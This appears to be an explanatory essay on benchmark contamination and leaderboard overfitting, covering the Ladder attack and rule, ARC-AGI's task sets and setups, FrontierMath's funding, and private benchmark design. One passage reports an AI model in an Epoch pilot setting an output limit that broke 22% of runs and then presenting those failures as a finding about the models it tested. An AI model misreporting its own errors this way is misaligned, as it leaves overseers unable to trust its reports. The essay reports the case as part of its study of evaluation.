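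The way the researchers accessed the clinical tools may also have lowered those tools' scores. The NYU team queried the general models by program but typed every question into the clinical tools' web pages, because the companies offered no programmatic access. Wu and colleagues tested clinical products both ways and got lower results by hand in every case. The tests by hand took place somewhat earlier, so later updates may account for some of the difference. The reviewers called the NYU team's arrangement unfair and suggested matching the length or format of the answers. The team declined, arguing that length and layout are part of what a clinician gets. That is reasonable for the clinical tools, which doctors use through the same web pages, but a doctor who opens ChatGPT does not get the settings the team chose for GPT-5.2.

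### What a buyer could infer

A hospital could conclude from the NYU study that specialised medical tools do not necessarily give better answers. On everyday queries, the physicians rated the two clinical tools about the same as Google's free search summaries. An individual subscription to UpToDate with its AI tool cost about $699 a year, while OpenEvidence was free to American clinicians and carried advertising.

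The hospital could not conclude that general models are equally safe. The physicians flagged harmful content at similar rates for all six systems, but 100 queries are too few to compare rare, dangerous mistakes. NOHARM is better suited to that comparison, and it gives a buyer reason to expect fewer severe errors from the four clinical tools it tested, at least on difficult outpatient cases. UpToDate was not one of them, and OpenEvidence is the only clinical tool in both the NYU study and the main NOHARM tests.

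Neither ranking shows which system suits a particular use. Adam Rodman, a senior author on NOHARM, told Spichak that he looks up simple facts such as drug doses in OpenEvidence but uses a general model for tricky cases. NOHARM's results on difficult cases would suggest the opposite choice. Neither study scored citations, a main selling point of clinical tools. When Feng and colleagues displayed citations, OpenEvidence led by 59 points on source quality and 36 on accuracy.

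A buyer in late 2026 would also get different software from the versions tested. OpenEvidence announced in September that a new model, Osler, would become its default, and the general models have newer versions too. A hospital could learn more by collecting its own doctors' recent questions, running them through the current products as its staff would use them, and having specialists rate the answers without knowing which product wrote them.

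## Private test sets: ARC-AGI, FrontierMath and their limits

A private test set consists of items that developers have not seen, such as a hospital's own doctors' questions when it uses them to test products. GSM1k was originally private, Scale AI withholds 858 tasks of SWE-bench Pro, and the NOHARM team withholds 70% of its cases. Secrecy keeps developers from training on the questions, but they can still learn a little about the answers from every score they receive.

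### What a score gives away

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no skill at the task. Suppose a competition has *n* yes-or-no questions with hidden answers and returns a score for every submission.

1. The attacker fills in *k* answer sheets at random and submits them all.
2. The attacker throws away every sheet that scored below 50%.
3. For each question, the attacker takes the majority answer among the remaining sheets and submits the result.

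With 4,000 questions, the score of a random answer sheet typically differs from 50% by about 0.8 points. The sheets that score above 50% average about 50.6%, and taking a majority vote among them on each question amplifies that small edge. After 400 submissions, about 200 sheets are above 50%, and their combined answers score about 57%. After 1,000 submissions, the combined score is about 61%.

As long as the gain is small, it is roughly

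gain ≈ 0.22 × √(*k*/*n*)

so four times as many submissions double it. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack gains an amount of this order, which is the worst case that Feldman and colleagues started from. Combining the lucky sheets is also far more effective than picking one, since the luckiest of 400 random sheets would score only about 52.3%. On fresh questions, the combined sheet scores 50%. All of the extra seven points are test-specific gain.

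When a team tries hundreds of small changes and merges the ones that raised the score into one model, some of those changes will have raised it only by luck. This is similar to submitting random answers, though no serious developer does that.

The competition platform Kaggle limited how often teams could submit and rounded scores to five decimal places. The submission limit helps because it reduces *k*. The rounding has almost no effect, because with 4,000 questions a single answer changes the score by 0.00025, which is still visible at five decimal places.

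### The Ladder rule

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to report less. Their Ladder rule remembers a team's best reported score and compares each new submission with it:

- if the new score beats the best by more than a set margin *η*, the leaderboard reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of *η*;
- otherwise it repeats the old best.

With a margin of one point and a best score so far of 70%, submissions that score 55% and 70.6% both get the reply "70%", while one that scores 71.4% gets "71%". The random-guess attack fails because it depends on distinguishing an answer sheet that scores 50.5% from one that scores 49.5%, and the leaderboard no longer shows the difference.

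With a margin of one point, the reported score can rise only about a hundred times, however many submissions a team makes. Between rises, the team sees the same score and learns only that it has not improved enough. This limits how many different sequences of scores the team could see, and therefore how many different models it could build in response. The guarantee holds because a large enough test set will score all of those models accurately at once.

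Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the reported best score is very likely to stay within an error of order

(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3)

of the true accuracy of the best model so far. The number of submissions now appears only inside a logarithm. With 4,000 questions, going from a thousand submissions to a million multiplies √*k* by 32 but raises this bound by only 13%. They also show that no rule can push the error below the order of √(log *k* / *n*).

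The bound is a weak guarantee for any particular benchmark. For a thousand submissions, the formula requires more than 40,000 questions to guarantee with 95% confidence that the best reported score is within ten points of the true value, while SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks.

The rule did much better than that in experiments. Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its own margin, at about one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best one. They attacked a leaderboard of 4,000 random labels, and the reported score rose no more than chance would explain among random submissions. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on judging photographs. The rankings hardly changed, and the few swaps in the top ten were between entries too close to separate statistically. The rule therefore did little harm to honest entrants, at least in a competition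 that had already shown little overfitting.

The same reasoning may explain why Roelofs and colleagues found so little overfitting across Kaggle competitions. Entrants who use the leaderboard only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their last one are applying the Ladder rule themselves.

A team can weaken the rule's protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of questions needed under the rule grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer that enters 27 variants under code names, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena, would count as 27 accounts unless the organiser linked them. The rule also deals only with scores, but when a commercial language model is tested on its developer's servers, the developer receives the questions too.

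### ARC-AGI's three sets

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are designed to manage that exposure. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A random grid is almost never right, so the yes-or-no attack would not work here.

ARC-AGI tasks are meant to be easy for people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who took the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. Two to ten members of the public attempted each ARC-AGI-2 task, and at least two solved it.

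The nonprofit that runs the benchmarks, ARC Prize, sorts the tasks by who may see them.

| Set | Who sees the tasks | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research and practice |
| Semi-private | Companies whose models take the test through their own servers | Scores of commercial models |
| Private | A few trusted people | Final ranking in the ARC Prize competition |

Companies must agree not to keep any data from the semi-private set, but ARC Prize concedes that some tasks may still leak over time. As safeguards, it releases a new version about once a year and monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores. If the gap narrows, semi-private tasks may have leaked, but this is hard to interpret once models do well, because two scores near 100% are always close.

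ARC Prize also tells companies not to use its evaluations as a development tool, which limits the number of scores they can learn from. It generally tests commercial models only from companies with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, reasoning that paying customers force a company to build models that work in general. Llama 4 is a reason to doubt this, since Meta, a large company with plenty of users, still submitted a special version of the model to a leaderboard.

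The private set gives the cleanest evidence because entrants submit their programs without seeing the tasks. In the 2025 competition, 1,455 teams made 15,154 submissions, and the best scored 24% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 (ARC Prize, 2025). In the 2026 competition, four teams passed 85% and the winner reached 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The winning programs run offline, so leaked tasks are unlikely to explain a rise of that size.

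### Practice on the public tasks

Even when a test's tasks are secret, developers can train a model on public tasks in the same format. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with far more computing. OpenAI had trained the tested version on about three quarters of the public training tasks. The rules allowed this, since those tasks are meant for practice. But nobody had tested a version without that training, so outsiders could not tell how much it contributed to the score.

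A year later, ARC Prize found signs that such practice had become part of ordinary training. ARC-AGI's public display shows the digits in its grids as colours, such as green for 3, but models receive the grids as digits. The test prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, yet Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the digits by those colours in its reasoning. ARC Prize concluded that the model had seen a good deal of ARC data in training.

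This resembles the skill at multiple choice that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in newer models, and it does not show that the model had seen any hidden task. Practice in the format matters more here because ARC-AGI is meant to test how well a system handles new problems, and puzzles are no longer very new to a model that has practised on thousands like them. A private set drawn from the same family of puzzles cannot distinguish the effect of practice from an ability to handle new problems.

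### One hidden test, two setups

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static grids with small games without instructions. A model has to find out what its actions do and what the goal is, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

A game can take hundreds of actions, so the score also depends on what the model can remember. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI argued in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that commercial developers tune the surrounding software to each model, whereas the software in this test was deliberately generic. It reran the model with two of its own features, one that kept the model's reasoning between steps and one that summarised old material instead of cutting it off. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without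 any company's special settings keeps the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

By September, ARC Prize was reporting results from two setups. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, called the provider adapter, lets the model use the memory features its developer built. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private games at each level of reasoning effort.

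| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher on OpenAI's setup with reasoning switched off than on the standard setup with maximum reasoning. On the standard setup, it scored lower with a little reasoning than with none. A model that does not reason in private may put more of its thinking into the notes, which are kept, but the scores alone are not enough to tell whether this is the explanation.

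In November the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Which model ranks first can depend on the setup. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, slightly behind GPT-6.2 Astra, but on the standard setup Mowshowitz reports 79% for Fable, almost nine points ahead.

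I would be wrong to call the 100% inflated.

 

People who use GPT-6.2 Astra through OpenAI's own software get those memory features, so the adapter score is more realistic for them. The standard score is better for comparing models under equal conditions. Mixing the two is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely shared comparison set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different setups. On the standard setup, there was still a very large rise, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

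### FrontierMath and its funder

The worry with ARC-AGI is that tasks leak to the companies being tested, but one of those companies, OpenAI, had paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of unpublished problems written by mathematicians, each with an answer a computer could check. The best models at the time solved under 2% of them. In December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25%.

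Around the time of that announcement, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper. It later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch's contract had kept it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying.

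There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement. But a promise not to train on the problems does not rule out using the scores to choose between versions of a model, or commissioning practice problems on the same topics.

Epoch's safeguard was a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch could compare scores on these with scores on the other problems, as the NOHARM team did with its private and public cases, but a set of 50 is only enough to detect a large difference. For a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, the gap between its scores on 50 problems and on 250 others has a standard error of nearly seven points, so a gap of ten points could easily be chance. OpenAI would also receive the held-out questions, and Wang and Heckel's experiments show that a model can gain from training on questions alone.

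The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This model differed from the one OpenAI had announced, and Epoch used a newer set of problems and probably less computing. The lower score therefore does not show that OpenAI's 25% was false. Outsiders could not find out which difference mattered because they could not run the test.

The newest scores are easier to trust. The best model solved about 5% of Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest level, when the tier launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 98% of a revised version according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, or 97.6% according to Latent Space. A score that high leaves little room for a gap between problems OpenAI could see and problems it could not. Even at 97.6%, if Epoch had held out two fifths of the tier and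 every miss fell among those problems, the score on them would still be 94%.

Better evidence comes from outside the benchmark. OpenAI says Astra had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, whose answers could not have leaked because nobody knew them. Epoch now runs a separate benchmark of open problems, which does not need to be kept secret. However, the problems vary so much in difficulty that the number solved is a poor way to compare two models.

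### Two models tied on an index

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch also tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff marked the results against the rubric they would apply to a colleague, where 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

In October the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

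*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two were roughly tied, however, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

Tuning to the benchmarks in the index could produce a gap like this, and Hong and colleagues mention it as one reason scores overstate usefulness. They also explain the gap without gaming, because most benchmarks stick to tasks that are easy to grade. In October the models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. Two models can be equally good at well-defined work but differ on work that requires judgement. The study cannot separate these explanations, and its graders applied one organisation's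 preferences.

Another test of professional work ranked the models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, although the model was weak at software engineering. The 17 points are therefore good evidence that the index misses something about Epoch's work, but much weaker evidence that it misses something about work in general.

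Epoch also makes its test harder as models improve. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. This is a sensible way to find out what models still cannot do, but models may have improved even if scores stay flat from one round to the next.

### Secret questions, published design

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, propose keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. They define content as the questions, the answer key and the scoring rules, and design as the account of what the test is meant to measure, together with the evidence that it does.

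They use the SAT, the American college admission test, as their model before comparing four AI benchmarks. The College Board, which runs the SAT, keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

| Benchmark | Content | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Face Recognition Vendor Test, run by a US government institute | Secret, often even after the test | Published protocols and error analyses |
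| SEAL, run by Scale AI | Secret | Broad categories only |
| Chatbot Arena | New prompts from visitors, known rating formula | Fairly open |
| HELM, run by Stanford | Almost all public | Fully documented |

The case for hiding test content draws on economic theory. In one model that Truong and colleagues discuss, an employer rewards a worker on several measures but does not reveal how much each one counts. A worker who dislikes risk then spreads effort across all of them instead of concentrating on the most rewarding. A developer that did not know which skills counted most in a benchmark would have a similar reason to improve its AI model broadly. The result assumes, among other things, that the worker knows better than the employer which tasks come easily.

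Hiding the scoring rules seems to me the weakest part of the proposal.

 

Chatbot Arena's rating formula was public, so outsiders could argue about the ratings and LMArena could correct them for style. HealthBench's formula was also public, and researchers who studied it found that its weighted sum rewards long lists.

Keeping questions secret also makes errors in them harder to find. Outsiders found many of the broken tasks in the public part of SWE-bench Pro, but nobody outside Scale AI can audit the private part in the same way. Errors in a hidden test can last for years, and a developer whose model loses points to a wrong answer key cannot show it.

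Outsiders have to trust whoever runs a private test, and that organisation often has interests of its own. Truong and colleagues note that Scale AI sells training data to companies whose models it also ranks, so its clients' data may resemble its tests even if no questions leak. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI laboratories, but it publishes the donors' names, gives donors no access to hidden tasks, and has an outside academic panel review its methods. FrontierMath had none of this openness at first, which damaged its reputation more than the funding alone probably would have.

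The risk of exposure is also greater than for the SAT, because a company can log an entire test the first time its model takes it, while a student remembers only a few questions. Agreements to retain no data reduce the risk, but outsiders have to trust that companies comply, as with NOHARM's private cases. Testers could avoid this problem by running models on their own machines, as the ARC Prize competition does, but companies rarely hand over the weights of their best models. Scale AI has instead excluded models that may already have seen its prompts.

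### Replacing the questions

If test questions will eventually be exposed, the tester has to keep writing new ones. New questions also undo whatever a developer has learned from earlier scores, because *k* restarts at zero.

Some benchmarks take dated questions from public sources and count only those newer than the model. LiveCodeBench does this with problems from programming contests, and LiveBench adds questions based on recent mathematics competitions, papers and news. The dates can also expose contamination. Truong and colleagues note that GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the contest site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. Anyone can check such questions, which is a large advantage over a secret set. But a question is no longer new once a later model's training data extends past its date, and the tester has to know when that data ends.

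Chatbot Arena gets new prompts every day at almost no cost, but developers see the ones sent to their models, so the prompts are new but not secret. A program can also generate endless questions from templates, but a model can learn the template without having seen the exact question.

ARC Prize changes the type of task between versions, as well as the individual tasks. Of these approaches, only this one does much to limit the advantage of practising a task format, but it is slow. New versions arrive roughly once a year, and GPT-6 Astra, using OpenAI's adapter, nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 about six months after the benchmark's release.

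Replacing questions also makes scores hard to compare over time, because the new questions may be harder. The tester can rerun the old model on the new questions if its developer still offers it. The tester can also carry some old questions into the new test, but those questions then stay exposed for longer. Comparing scores on ARC-AGI's grid puzzles with scores on its games hardly makes sense, because solving a puzzle and learning a game are different tasks.

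New questions may also differ from the old ones in other ways. A prize winner in the ARC-AGI-3 competition told ARC Prize (2026) that results on the public games were a poor guide to the hidden leaderboard. An entrant who finds this has good reason to rely on leaderboard scores instead, and each score reveals a little more about the hidden games.
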